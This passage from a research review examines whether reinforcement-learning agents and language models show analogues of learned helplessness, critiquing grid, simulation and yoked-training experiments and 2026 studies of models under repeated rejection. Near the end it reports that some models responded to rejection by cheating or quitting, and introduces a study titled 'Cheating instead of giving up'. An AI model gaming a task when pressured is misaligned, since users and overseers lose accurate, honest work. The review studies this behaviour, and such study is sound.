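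The difference affected behaviour when agents had to give up reward to get information. In one of the games, one machine in ten gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh machine never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward revealed which of the ten was the good one. In tasks that required agents to seek information in this way, only those that also learned to predict found the optimal strategy. Similarly, an agent unsure of its control has to risk a penalty to find out whether acting works.

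### If some training tasks were uncontrollable

Suppose a designer mixes uncontrollable tasks into the training of a memory agent. The theory predicts two effects, in different places.

Training should encode the share of controllable tasks in the agent's weights, as its prior. An agent trained on single-trial tasks, of which only one in ten is controllable, should learn to wait. If the designer then froze its weights and made every task controllable, an agent whose memory was reset before each task would keep waiting indefinitely, because it could not learn from one task to the next. An agent trained on ten-trial tasks would do well, because it would still try once in each task.

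The second effect concerns memory within an episode. Let each episode contain two tasks in a row, an exposure task and a test task, and let c be the probability in training that both are of the same type. If half of all tasks are controllable and the first one turns out not to be, the second is controllable with probability 1 − c. Using the thresholds from the worked example, in which one attempt reveals the type of task, the agent should give up on the second task without trying under these conditions:

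| Trials in the second task | Agent gives up if c is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.995 |

At c = 0.5, the first task gives no information about the second, so the agent should ignore it. A designer could therefore make an agent prone to helplessness or immune to it just by choosing c. A helpless agent of this kind would have learned something true about its training, and would go wrong only in a test that broke the pattern. The three groups would be easy to create from three copies of an agent with identical weights. One copy would go through the first task with control, one would go through it with yoked outcomes, and one would skip it, so only their memories would differ at the start of the second.

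This is still a prediction, but one experiment comes close to testing its first part. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) describes memory agents that played an "observe or bet" game. On each trial, an agent either watched what the machines paid without earning anything, or placed a bet without seeing the result. In each block of trials, the game replaced the agent's bets with random ones at a fixed probability. When it replaced every bet, observing was pointless because the agent could not use what it learned.

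Agents trained only on reward did not learn to adjust to how much control they had. Agents with one extra unit, trained to predict how effective their actions were, did adjust, and their results resembled those of people playing the same game. The level of control also showed up in the two main patterns of activity in the memory of agents with the extra unit, but not in the memory of the reward-only agents. The same held in a second game, where agents could "sleep" to make their later actions more reliable.

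So mixing in tasks with little control wasn't enough on its own in this case. One likely reason is that the agents never saw the results of their bets. Alver and Precup point out more generally that a memory agent can't update its belief about the task when rewards are too rare to be informative.

The crucial addition in *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, by Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield, is again a prediction, here of mismatches between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out. The researchers also trained some agents to overestimate or underestimate their control. These agents behaved abnormally, in ways that partly matched the behavior of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits.

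This internal estimate of control is the nearest thing to an efficacy belief in a simulated agent. It follows the agent's true level of control, and distorting it changes the agent's behaviour. But the researchers built the estimate in and distorted it through training. The experiment doesn't show that a period of uncontrollable outcomes would lower the estimate, or that a lowered estimate would carry over to a different game.

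### A trap in a grid

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) makes the most explicit attempt to produce and cure helplessness in an artificial agent. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 20-by-20 grid. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for bumping into a wall, and loses 0.01 for an ordinary step. Every action in a 5-by-5 trap zone in the middle of the grid loses 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps.

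Shahid compared three agents that estimate the value of actions with neural networks of the same size. The first is a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which explores by making some moves at random. The second adds a curiosity bonus, a reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Shahid expected this bonus to fade in the trap, where the penalties are perfectly predictable. The third has the Agency Circuit, loosely modelled on the prefrontal cortex and the raphe nucleus.

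The circuit works as follows:

1. A small recurrent network reads the last 50 steps and outputs a "helplessness" score between 0 and 1. Its training target is the total reward over the next 20 steps if that total is negative, and zero otherwise, rescaled so that a heavier loss gives a higher score.
2. The circuit multiplies the score by one minus a "control" value.
3. If the result exceeds 0.8, the agent is inside the trap zone, and at least ten steps have passed since the last intervention, the circuit overrides the agent and makes one random move.
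4. That move pushes the control value towards 1. It then shrinks by half a percent per step.

Over ten training runs, the DQN and the curious agent reached the goal in almost no episodes. Once in the trap, they stayed for nearly the whole episode, often moving in a loop. The agent with the circuit learned to get out quickly and had a high success rate.

Shahid then froze the trained agents and changed how the trap worked. In the "sticky" trap, moves failed 90% of the time, and in the "teleporter" trap, any action sent the agent back to the start. The agent with the circuit still did well in both, while the other two never succeeded. Shahid concludes that the circuit learned a general skill for recovering from helplessness.

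### Punishment is not lack of control

The agents in the original trap had control throughout. Their moves worked as they did elsewhere, and an agent in the central square was three steps from the edge of the zone. On a square at the edge, stepping outwards ended the penalties and stepping inwards didn't, so ΔP for ending them was 1. The agents' position was therefore comparable to that of the dogs that could stop the shocks.

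The rewards also make the failure of the two simpler agents puzzling. Staying in the trap for a whole episode loses 50 points, while walking out from the centre loses 0.3. If these agents stayed anyway, they had learned the wrong values for their moves, and their failure wasn't a response to having no control.

The helplessness score doesn't measure control either. It predicts losses, which can be large or absent with or without control:

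| Situation | Does the outcome depend on the agent? | Helplessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties that stop when the agent walks out | Yes | High while it stays |
| Penalties wherever it goes | No | High |
| Free rewards whatever it does | No | Zero |
| Rewards for a move it has learned to make | Yes | Zero |

A score that tracked control would separate the first and last rows from the middle two. Methods for measuring control already exist. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) intervenes on an agent's actions and tests statistically which of its observations change as a result. With simulated running and walking bodies, the method flagged none of a set of added variables when they were independent of the agent, and all of them once about 5% of their variation came from the agent's actions.

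Shahid's paper is also inconsistent about the penalty for each step in the trap, which is −0.1 in the text but −2.0 in a figure of the same grid. With Shahid's discounting, an agent loses 1.8 points over 20 steps in the trap if the penalty is −0.1, and 36.4 if it is −2.0. It loses 18.2 points over 20 steps of walking into a wall. If −0.1 is right, an agent pushing against a wall should get a far higher helplessness score than one caught in the trap.

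It is also unclear how the forced moves could have rescued the agent. They come from the same four moves the agent always has, and after the early part of training, exploration already makes about one move in ten random. Forced moves are also very rare under the published settings. If one pushes the control value close to 1, the value takes about 320 steps to fall below 0.2, and the score can't cross the threshold again until it does. An episode would then have at most two forced moves, and the ten-step pause would make no difference. Either the program worked differently from the description, or something other than the forced moves explains much of the difference between the agents.

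Shahid argues that a forced move restores the agent's belief that its actions have effects. But the part of the agent that chooses ordinary moves receives only its position on the grid, not the control value, which only affects when the next forced move can happen. A forced move may still help by taking the agent to a square where it has learned better values, much as dragging the helpless dogs across the box put them where the shock stopped. Unlike the dogs, which eventually crossed by themselves, an agent whose weights are frozen can't learn from being moved.

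One of the circuit's three conditions for intervening is that the agent is inside the trap zone, and the designer also supplies the boundaries of that zone. In the tests with new traps, Shahid changed how the central trap worked but left it in the centre, so the boundaries were still correct. The circuit therefore didn't have to detect an unfamiliar trap from experience alone.

The teleporter trap is the only one of the three in which the agent's choice of move makes no difference, because every move takes it out of the trap and back to the start. A forced move has the same effect, so the circuit has nothing to fix. To succeed, an agent has to avoid walking into the zone again, and the simpler agents' failure can't come from sitting passively inside it. The sticky trap reduces control but doesn't eliminate it. Each step takes ten attempts on average, so the agent can walk out of the centre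 in about 30 attempts.

The two simpler agents had never learned to reach the goal, so their failure in the new traps isn't evidence that helplessness spread. Only the success of the agent with the circuit carried over to the new traps. Of the five conditions for a full analogue, the experiment clearly meets only the second, that the test is a task the agent could solve.

A fairly small change would turn the grid into a test of control. One copy of an agent could end the penalties by walking out, while a yoked copy's penalties would end only when the first copy got out. Both would then enter a solvable trap in another part of the grid, as would a third copy with no earlier exposure to the penalties. The agent would need a different input, though, because each square in Shahid's grid has its own input to the network. This makes the network behave somewhat like a table and limits how much it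 can apply what it learns in one place to another.

### Passivity under simulated adversity

*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates a harsh childhood. The agents face a random series of threats, prey and possible allies, and choose among actions such as fighting, fleeing and befriending. Each agent tries to protect its physical condition and its social standing, which comes from dominance for some agents and from helping for others. If either runs out, the agent "dies" and starts again.

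A separate small network predicts the reward of each action. Hu included learned helplessness as an option the agent takes when the predicted loss from every other action is too great. The agent takes a second passive option, apathy, when no action has a large enough predicted gain.

Hu ran 200 simulations of 1,500 steps for each type of agent at each of three levels of threat, on a scale from 0 to 100:

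| Strength of threats | Helplessness in dominance-seeking agents | Helplessness in helping agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 0% | 0% |
| 40–60 | 0% | 0% |
| 80–100 | 15.2% | 0% |

No agent became apathetic. Hu concludes that harsh conditions made the agents avoid risk rather than lose interest in reward, and that helplessness can be a reasonable response to overwhelming danger.

As in the grid, the experiment varied how bad things were rather than how much control the agents had. Under Hu's formula, the physical loss from a fight is the amount by which 1.1 times the threat's strength exceeds the agent's condition. An agent with a condition of 60 loses nothing against a threat of 30 or 50, but 39 points against a threat of 90. Strong threats may also reduce an agent's influence over what happens, but the design can't separate that effect from the greater losses. Fighting and fleeing still have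 different consequences, so the outcome depends on what the agent does.

The comparison between the two types of agent also points to expected losses. Both faced equally strong threats, but only the dominance-seeking agents became helpless. The two types differ in which rewards they learn from.

The simulation also has no later phase in which conditions improve. Hu counted passive choices while the adversity was still going on, so they may have been the best choices available. The networks have no memory of past events beyond what is in their weights, and the passive option is, by definition, a response to low expected value. An experiment on learned helplessness has to rule out the possibility that passivity was the best response to current conditions.

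One result does resemble the animal findings. Dominance-seeking agents under strong threat split into two groups over 1,000 further runs, choosing helplessness about 20% of the time in 704 runs and almost never in the other 296. The dogs given inescapable shock split in a similar proportion, perhaps because of their earlier lives. Hu's agents had no such history, and Hu attributes their split to the chance order of early events.

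Friendlier agents were helpless much less often (a correlation of −0.91). Hu compares this to the protective effect of good relationships in people. But the measures of friendliness and helplessness are both based on how often an agent behaved that way during the same run, so part of the correlation may arise because time spent on one leaves less for the other.

*Learned Helplessness Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Usatova, 2022) proposed a smaller project in which the outcomes really were uncontrollable. A simulated rat would go through a maze with inescapable shocks while Usatova varied four settings that stand for brain chemicals. The serotonin setting, for instance, controls how far ahead the agent looks. The published abstract lists expected results but no findings, and it describes no yoked comparison.

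## A yoked experiment on language-model training

Schulz compared copies of a language model that had control with yoked copies that lacked it, a comparison that neither Shahid nor Hu made with their agents. The copies with control later learned new tasks faster. It is less clear whether control, let alone a belief about control, explains much of the difference.

### The trouble with yoked animals

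Russell Church published an objection to yoking in 1964. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a rabbit can avoid a shock by blinking in time, but only shocks teach it to blink. A quick rabbit needs 10 shocks to learn, and a slow one needs 50.

| Rabbit with control | Shocks each rabbit gets | Does it learn? | Does its yoked partner learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | Yes | No |
| Slow | 50 | Yes | Yes |

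The rabbits with control do better on average across the two arrangements, even though control didn't help them. Assigning the roles by coin toss doesn't fix this, and neither does testing more pairs, because a mismatch between the two rabbits can only hurt the yoked one.

In *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, Cormier (1974) tested for the bias in 228 rabbits, in one experiment by matching the animals before pairing them. Cormier concluded that the apparent benefit of control in eyelid conditioning came from the bias, and suspected that other yoked experiments had the same problem.

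Unlike two rabbits, two identical copies of a network start with no difference in how quickly they learn. Random draws soon make them differ, but Schulz argues that these draws favour neither copy. This argument is convincing for the start of training but slightly less so for later stages of the first experiment. There, the copy with control still determined the rewards, which became more frequent as it settled on the right answer, so their timing followed that copy's progress. The second experiment removed this problem by fixing the answers and rewards in advance.

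### A game with two buttons

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trained only 37.7 million of its parameters, in the last four of its 28 layers. In the game, the model responds to a text prompt by choosing A or B twice, and it can receive a reward only after the second choice. With A written as 0 and B as 1, the possible answers are 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Schulz first taught the model to answer 10 in this game and 01 in a second game. Each copy then played the first game 512 times, over 64 updates of eight plays each. The copy with control received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it answered 10, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, so ΔP was 0.8. On each play, the yoked copy received the same reward as the copy with control, regardless of its own answer.

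Both copies also lost 0.2 whenever their first answer was 1, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. Once the copy with control had settled on 10, the average payoffs were roughly these:

| Answer | Copy with control | Yoked copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 11 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 00 or 01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After every eight plays, training made the answers with the higher rewards in that group more likely and the rest less likely. Each update also included some practice on the second game, and this practice was identical for every copy.

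Over the first eight pairs, the copies with control answered 10 in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies answered 00 in 2,369 plays, compared with 23 for the copies with control. The yoked copies had started out with the rule "answer 10" and had mostly dropped it. They were right to, because starting with 1 lost them 0.2 and gained them nothing. The change therefore isn't helplessness, though Schulz compares it to the behavior of the yoked dogs, which pressed their panels less.

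### Learning something new

Schulz carried only the two copies' weights from exposure into the test. Schulz first put the weights on a common scale, because exposure might have rescaled the copies differently, and some rescalings change how fast a network trains without changing its answers.

The test used the same kind of game in a new "room", with X and Y in place of A and B. Each copy learned each of the four answers (00, 01, 10 and 11) in a separate run of 32 updates. Practice alone could make a copy quicker to relearn 10, but 01 reverses that rule, and 00 and 11 had never earned the frequent reward. Schulz measured the average payoff after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, averaged the six results, and subtracted the payoff before the first update. One point is a hundredth of a reward.

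By this measure, copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so they differed in how fast they learned rather than in their final scores.

Because gains are measured from each copy's own start, a copy that starts lower gains more than another that finishes at the same level. On 00 and 11, the copies with control started lower, by 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points in the probability of giving the right answer. But after four updates they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points, so they did more than catch up.

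Schulz replicated the effect twice. Across eight new starting models, each trained separately on the two original rules, copies with control gained 3.02 points more, and the difference was positive for every starting model. On Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times as large, the difference was 3.90 points and was positive for all four starting models.

The result for the reversed rule replicated less well. In the original eight pairs, the advantage was at least 3.27 points on every target, but with the new starting models it was 0.61 on 01, and the interval (−0.52 to 1.82) included zero. Every copy had kept practising 01 in the second game and already gave that answer often, which left less room to improve. Still, this was the weakest result, although it should have been the best evidence that the copies with control learn faster in general.

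### Help from control or harm from its absence

A gap between twins doesn't show which of them changed. Schulz therefore trained reference copies that did the shared practice on the second game but received no rewards in the first. They play the part of the dogs that received no shocks. On the eight new starting models, the differences in points gained were:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Positive for |
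|---|---|---|---|
| With control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 | 8 of 8 |
| With control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, or slightly faster. If 512 plays with uncontrollable rewards had done them lasting harm, the last row would be clearly negative. This result goes against the 1976 theory of helplessness and fits the 2016 revision better, since the revision holds that subjects learn control rather than helplessness. The fit isn't perfect, because dogs with control only matched dogs that had received no shocks, whereas copies with control did better than the reference copies. Those copies more closely resemble the rats that could control their shocks and later held on to the warm spot longer than unshocked rats.

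The argument that uncontrollable rewards did no harm has a gap. The yoked copies also learned to avoid the 0.2 penalty, which taught them a little about control. If that lesson sped up their later learning by 2 points and the uncontrollable rewards slowed it by 1.4, the table would look about the same. Comparing a yoked group without the penalty to the same reference copies would show whether the uncontrollable rewards did harm.

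### How much was practice

The copies with control had given one answer in nearly all their plays, while their twins' answers had varied. To see how much this practice mattered, Schulz trained another set of copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, in the same order but without the rewards.

These clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, almost nine tenths of the 3.81-point advantage of the copies with control. Yet the clones had no rewards to control and no choice about what to answer. So in this experiment, control seems to have helped mostly by giving the copies something consistent to practise, and the reward itself seems to have contributed little. An ordinary agent would also benefit from control in this way, because control over rewards normally leads to practising whatever earns them.

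### Same answers, different rewards

Schulz's second experiment used answers written in advance, which removed the difference in practice between the copies. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. Of every eight plays, two had the answer 10 and two earned a reward, and this time none carried a penalty. The contingent copy earned its rewards on the two plays with the answer 10, while the noncontingent copy earned them on two plays chosen without regard to the answers.

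The test differed more from the original game because it had three options instead of two, required three answers in a row, and used a new prompt format. Schulz trained each copy directly on the correct sequence rather than with rewards, and measured the copy's probability of getting all three answers right.

Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies gained 8.67 percentage points more than their twins (7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. This shows that how rewards are matched to answers can change later learning even when the answers are identical. The two experiments used different tests and scales, so the result doesn't mean the effect had doubled.

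The experiment compared contingent copies only with noncontingent ones, so the figure can't show whether one group gained or the other lost. The contingent copies also started the test 2.92 points ahead. Schulz doesn't count this lead as a gain, but acknowledges that it can change how fast the probability rises.

A simple model shows how much a head start could matter. If training pushes on the log odds of the right answer, which has probability p, the speed at which p rises is proportional to:

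p(1 − p)²

Three answers with three options each make 27 possible sequences, so a copy that guesses is right about 4% of the time. The formula gives 0.037 at p = 0.04 and 0.061 at p = 0.07. A copy that starts three percentage points higher would therefore begin to improve about 1.6 times as fast, even if it were otherwise no better at learning. These starting values are invented and the real test is more complicated, but a difference in starting accuracy could explain some of the 8.67 points.

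### Reading the advantage from the weights

For the first experiment, Schulz could separate the effect of a copy's starting answers from the effect of how easily training moved them. The method uses the fact that small changes in a network's weights have roughly proportional effects on its outputs:

change in outputs ≈ J × (change in weights)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. In the simplest form of training, the weights change by −ηJᵀg, where g describes how the error depends on the outputs and η is the step size. Putting this into the first formula gives the effect of one training step on the outputs:

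change in outputs ≈ −ηJJᵀg

Because J appears twice, doubling it in a network with one weight and one output makes each step move the output four times as far, even if the network's current answer is unchanged. Two copies can therefore give the same answer and still respond very differently to the same training. The factor of four is only an illustration, because Schulz's optimizer also adjusts the size of each step.

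Schulz described each copy by its starting answers and its Jacobian, simulated the 32 updates of the test without training the copy, and saved the forecasts before running the test. The simulated learning curves were off by an average of 0.51 points over the first eight updates. Across the four targets, Schulz forecast an advantage of 3.08 to 5.39 points for copies with control and measured one of 3.27 to 5.39 points.

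Because the simulation has two separate parts, Schulz could mix them:

- When both twins had the starting model's Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the forecast advantage almost vanished, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points.
- When the twins swapped Jacobians, the forecast reversed, and the yoked copies came out ahead.

The first result rules out a head start as the main explanation in this experiment, but nobody has ruled it out for the second. The swap is good evidence that exposure changed how strongly training moves a copy's answers, though it was done inside a simulation and not between the networks themselves. It also doesn't explain why rewards that depend on the answers leave a network with a more responsive Jacobian, and Schulz leaves this open.

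A model's current performance can therefore be a poor guide to how fast it will learn. On 00 and 11, the better performer before the test was the slower learner. Work on larger models supports this. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, one version's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the model with the lowest error at the end of initial training isn't necessarily the one that does best after further training.

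### Control or a steady push

Schulz also raises the possibility that any training that pushes the answers consistently in one direction could produce the advantage. The arithmetic of the second experiment shows how uneven the pushes were.

The training algorithm weights each play by its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. With two rewards in eight plays, a rewarded play gets a weight of 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded play gets 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In the contingent copy, both positive weights always go to the answer 10, for a total of 12/7 per update, or about 110 over 64 updates. In the noncontingent copy, the rewards fall on 10 only by chance, so the weights on that answer average zero, and their total after 64 updates would typically be within about 5 of zero.

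These totals show that one copy was pushed steadily towards a single answer while the pushes on the other mostly cancelled out, though they aren't changes in probability. The clones in the first experiment also had a steady push, without any rewards, and got most of the benefit. The steady push is therefore at least as good an explanation as control.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the rewarded answer at every update, from 10 to 01 to 11 and so on. Rewards would still depend entirely on the answers, so the copy would have full control each time by the two-probability definition, but the updates would push it toward conflicting answers. If such copies learned no faster afterwards than noncontingent copies, consistency would be the better explanation.

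The result may also depend on the model having already learned the rewarded answer. Training strengthened an existing tendency in the contingent copies and randomly interfered with it in the noncontingent copies. Control over rewards for something unfamiliar might have a different effect, and Schulz lists this among the experiments still to do.

### Learning from another agent's actions

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney had already paired active and passive agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They modelled their design on a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around and another was carried along the same path. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. In their version, an active agent played Atari games while a passive agent with the same kind of network learned from the active agent's experience, in the same order.

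The passive agents generally failed to learn games that the active agents mastered from the same data. More surprisingly, when Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent and continued training the copy on games the original played, the copy's play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The cause was closer to overconfidence than to helplessness, though the two might look alike from the outside. A good player rarely makes bad moves, so the passive agent saw little evidence about them and sometimes overrated them. It never corrected the mistake because it didn't get to try those moves itself. When 10 to 20% of its experience came from its own play, the problem shrank considerably, and at 50% it disappeared.

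The passive agents learned from recorded games in which rewards depended on actions, though not their own, whereas Schulz's yoked copies chose their own answers but got rewards unrelated to those answers. In the second experiment neither copy chose its answers, so both were passive in the Atari study's sense, and passivity can't explain the gap between them. Ostrovski and colleagues also measured performance on the games the agents were already training on, and didn't test whether a passive history slows the learning of something new.

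### Damage to learning

Uncontrollable rewards favour one answer and then another a moment later, so they might have caused a loss of plasticity, as constantly changing targets can.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured this loss directly. They paused reinforcement-learning agents every 5,000 steps, trained duplicates of their networks to match ten random sets of targets, and recorded the error that remained after 2,000 steps. Their measure was:

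plasticity = baseline error − average error after the extra training

As the agents' main training went on, the duplicates took longer to reduce their errors, but they did not level off at a higher error, at least in the networks whose learning curves were examined. Schulz's slower copies behaved the same way, so slow learning alone can't distinguish lost plasticity from helplessness.

The cause of plasticity loss is hard to identify. Lyle and colleagues examined several possible causes across 128 agents, including large weights and units that had stopped responding. Each was associated with more plasticity in some tasks and less in others, so none could be the general explanation. The evidence instead suggested that the cause was the shape of the error surface, meaning how the error changes as the weights change. As this surface becomes more sharply curved, steady progress in training becomes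 harder.

Schulz's reference comparison shows no such damage, but it covers only 64 updates, while Lyle and colleagues measured loss of plasticity over thousands of steps. Longer exposure to rewards that follow no rule might still do harm. How abruptly the tasks change could matter too, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when they change gradually.

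If longer exposure did slow the yoked copies down, a follow-up could test what helps them recover. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the loss need not be permanent, because a network can enter a region where training is slow and later leave it. A network that has lost plasticity might therefore recover through almost any further training, whereas an agent held back by a belief that its actions don't matter should recover when it finds that they do.

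### No passivity at the test

The test was unlikely to reveal passivity. Unlike the dogs in the shuttle box, the copies in Schulz's first test could learn that an answer was rewarded without trying it. Each update used the exact average reward, calculated from the probabilities of all four answers, so training made the right answer more likely even if a copy rarely chose it, though the effect was weaker than for a common answer. In the second experiment, training supplied the correct sequence regardless of what the copy would have answered.

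The results don't look like passivity either. The yoked copies had answered 00 in more than half their plays, which avoids the penalty for starting with 1. If they had only become reluctant to incur that penalty, they should have done best when 00 was the right answer. They started ahead of their twins in that case, but after four updates the twins led by nearly ten points.

The second experiment is especially hard to explain by an efficacy belief. Its test involved no rewards and nothing for the copy to control, so it isn't obvious why a belief that actions matter would help. A general change in how strongly training moves the network's answers would help with any task, whether or not it involves control. Schulz also didn't look for an internal signal of control or ask the copies about it. The Jacobian describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights, and they can respond strongly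 even if the network represents nothing about its own influence.

The first experiment meets only some of the five conditions for a full analogue of learned helplessness. It had matched rewards and a solvable test, and its effect spread to new tasks. But the yoked subjects did not do worse than unexposed ones, and the effect that spread was mostly a benefit from consistent training rather than a deficit from lacking control.

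### Checks still to run

Schulz's paper came out in November 2026, and no other group appears to have published a reply or replication yet. The closest thing to a review is a follow-up that Schulz co-wrote, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026). It sets out the evidence needed before a change in a machine can count as a model of a psychiatric process, and applies that standard to 43 studies, including Schulz's own.

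One of their concerns is that a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people respond to misfortune and may simply reproduce those responses. For a change stored in the weights, they propose testing a "told copy", which reads about the training in its prompt but doesn't go through it. If the told copy shows the same change, going through the training wasn't needed to produce it. Schulz ran no told copies, so the follow-up rates the result as untested on this point.

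Text about helpless people doesn't seem the most pressing worry, because it is hard to see how it would make a network's answers respond less to training. A more serious item on their list is side effects of the training procedure, including practice on similar tasks and rewards that make later updates easier or harder. The steady push belongs in this category.

Schulz also used only Qwen models, and the effects of noncontingent rewards can vary greatly between language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, models from two other families improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved partly because it had already seen the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*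 (2025) found that random rewards gave the Qwen model at best small and unstable gains on newly generated arithmetic.

Mao and colleagues found that the stage of a model's earlier training matters too. They gave two versions of the same model identical answers and identical random rewards. The version from slightly later in training improved by an average of 13.7 points on one set of answers, and the earlier version by 2.9. These experiments don't contradict Schulz, because they measured the models' performance on the kind of task they were training on rather than how fast they learned something else. But they make it risky to assume that uncontrollable rewards would be as harmless to another model as they were to Qwen3-0.6B, the only model for which Schulz trained reference copies.

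Schulz proposes a test that could be run during the training of a real language model. Rewards in such training are often noisy, because grading programs can make mistakes and users' ratings can depend on their mood. Replacing a share q of the rewards with random ones that have the same average reduces ΔP to (1 − q) times its original value. Schulz predicts that the model's later learning will slow as q rises. The experiment would also need a group that trains on the same answers with no rewards, to tell whether control or consistency is responsible for any slowdown.

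## Language models after repeated rejection or failure in a conversation

During a conversation, a model's history is in its context, whereas Schulz's copies carried theirs in their weights. Within minutes, a user who rejects every answer can put a model through something like the dogs' session in the harness.

In 2026, researchers ran several experiments in which language models faced repeated rejection or failure. Depending on the model and the task, the models responded by using despairing language, cheating, quitting, or repeating the step that had just failed. Only quitting looks much like what the dogs did.

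### Distress that grows with each rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine language models by rejecting whatever they answered. Many conversations began with an impossible number puzzle. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way, and the prompt falsely said that a solution existed. Other conversations began with a factual question, a matter of opinion, or a request from a collection of real chats. The user then replied with some version of "No, that's not right" two to seven times.

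Another language model picked out the most negative passage in each reply and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (breakdown). Only openly distressed language counted as frustration, not trying many approaches. A second judge rescored 260 replies and came within one point of the first judge's score on 78% of them.

Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, averaged 1.5 on its first reply and 5.5 by its eighth. It scored 5 or more in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also wrote self-critical apologies, but without becoming incoherent as Gemma sometimes did. The Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models scored 5 or more in fewer than 1% of these conversations. All nine models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them.

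Soligo and colleagues then varied what the model could see while it worked on the impossible puzzles:

| What the model saw | Average frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | Rises from 1.5 to 5.5 | About 80% by turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with its own replies hidden | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
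| The whole history pasted into one message | Reaches 5.7 | 77% by turn 8 |

The second row shows that being stuck did not by itself increase the model's distress. The model made no progress in either version, but its distress grew only when the user rejected its answers. This also counts against lack of control as the cause, because the user's replies, "Continue" in one version and "No, that's not right" in the other, did not depend on what the model wrote, so ΔP was zero in both. However, a model that reads "Okay" may not realise that it has failed, and the 1976 theory depends on what the subject expects rather than on whether it actually has control.

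The third row suggests that Gemma was partly reacting to itself. It read its last apology and wrote a bigger one.

A model can also recognise that a conversation is hopeless and stay composed. In one chat, the user asked about a "De Monsa rule" and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it had already said it did not know the rule, that asking again would not change this, and that the user might be testing whether it would eventually invent something. The judge gave this reply 4 out of 10 for negative emotion, but the conclusion was sensible given that the user's feedback ignored the answers.

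### Training the distress in and out

Language models first learn to predict text, and further training then turns them into assistants. To find out which stage made Gemma so prone to expressing distress, Soligo and colleagues took the openings of some of its frustrated replies, had another model paraphrase them, and had different models continue them. When the openings were still neutral, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for the version trained only to predict text and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo models. The later training seems to have amplified the tendency in Gemma and suppressed it in the other two, though outsiders can't tell which part of Google's training was responsible.

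A small amount of extra training removed most of Gemma's frustrated replies. The researchers collected 280 pairs of replies, each with one frustrated and one calm reply to the same puzzle, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. They got the calm replies by adding reassurance to the prompt, such as telling Gemma that finding a solution and proving there was none were "both wins", and then deleted it from the training data. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on everyday requests that the training had not covered. Scores on math and reasoning tests did not drop. Training Gemma only to imitate calm replies did not work.

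The retrained model avoided distress spirals but was poor at recovering from them. When it continued text that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

Training on 280 puzzles reduced signs of emotion in Gemma's internal activity as well as in its writing, so the training changed more than the wording. Neither result shows whether Gemma had come to treat its efforts as useless, because the scores measured emotional language and performance on an impossible puzzle cannot get worse.

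### Cheating instead of giving up

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, looked at what a rejected model does as well as how it sounds. They used only Gemma 3 27B and put it under pressure in four settings, with 12 scenarios in each. For every scenario, a matched control kept the task and the number of turns but left out the pressure. A judge model scored the final reply for frustration:

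| Setting | Rejections | Under pressure | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Everyday requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A hostile partner who keeps moving the goalposts | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
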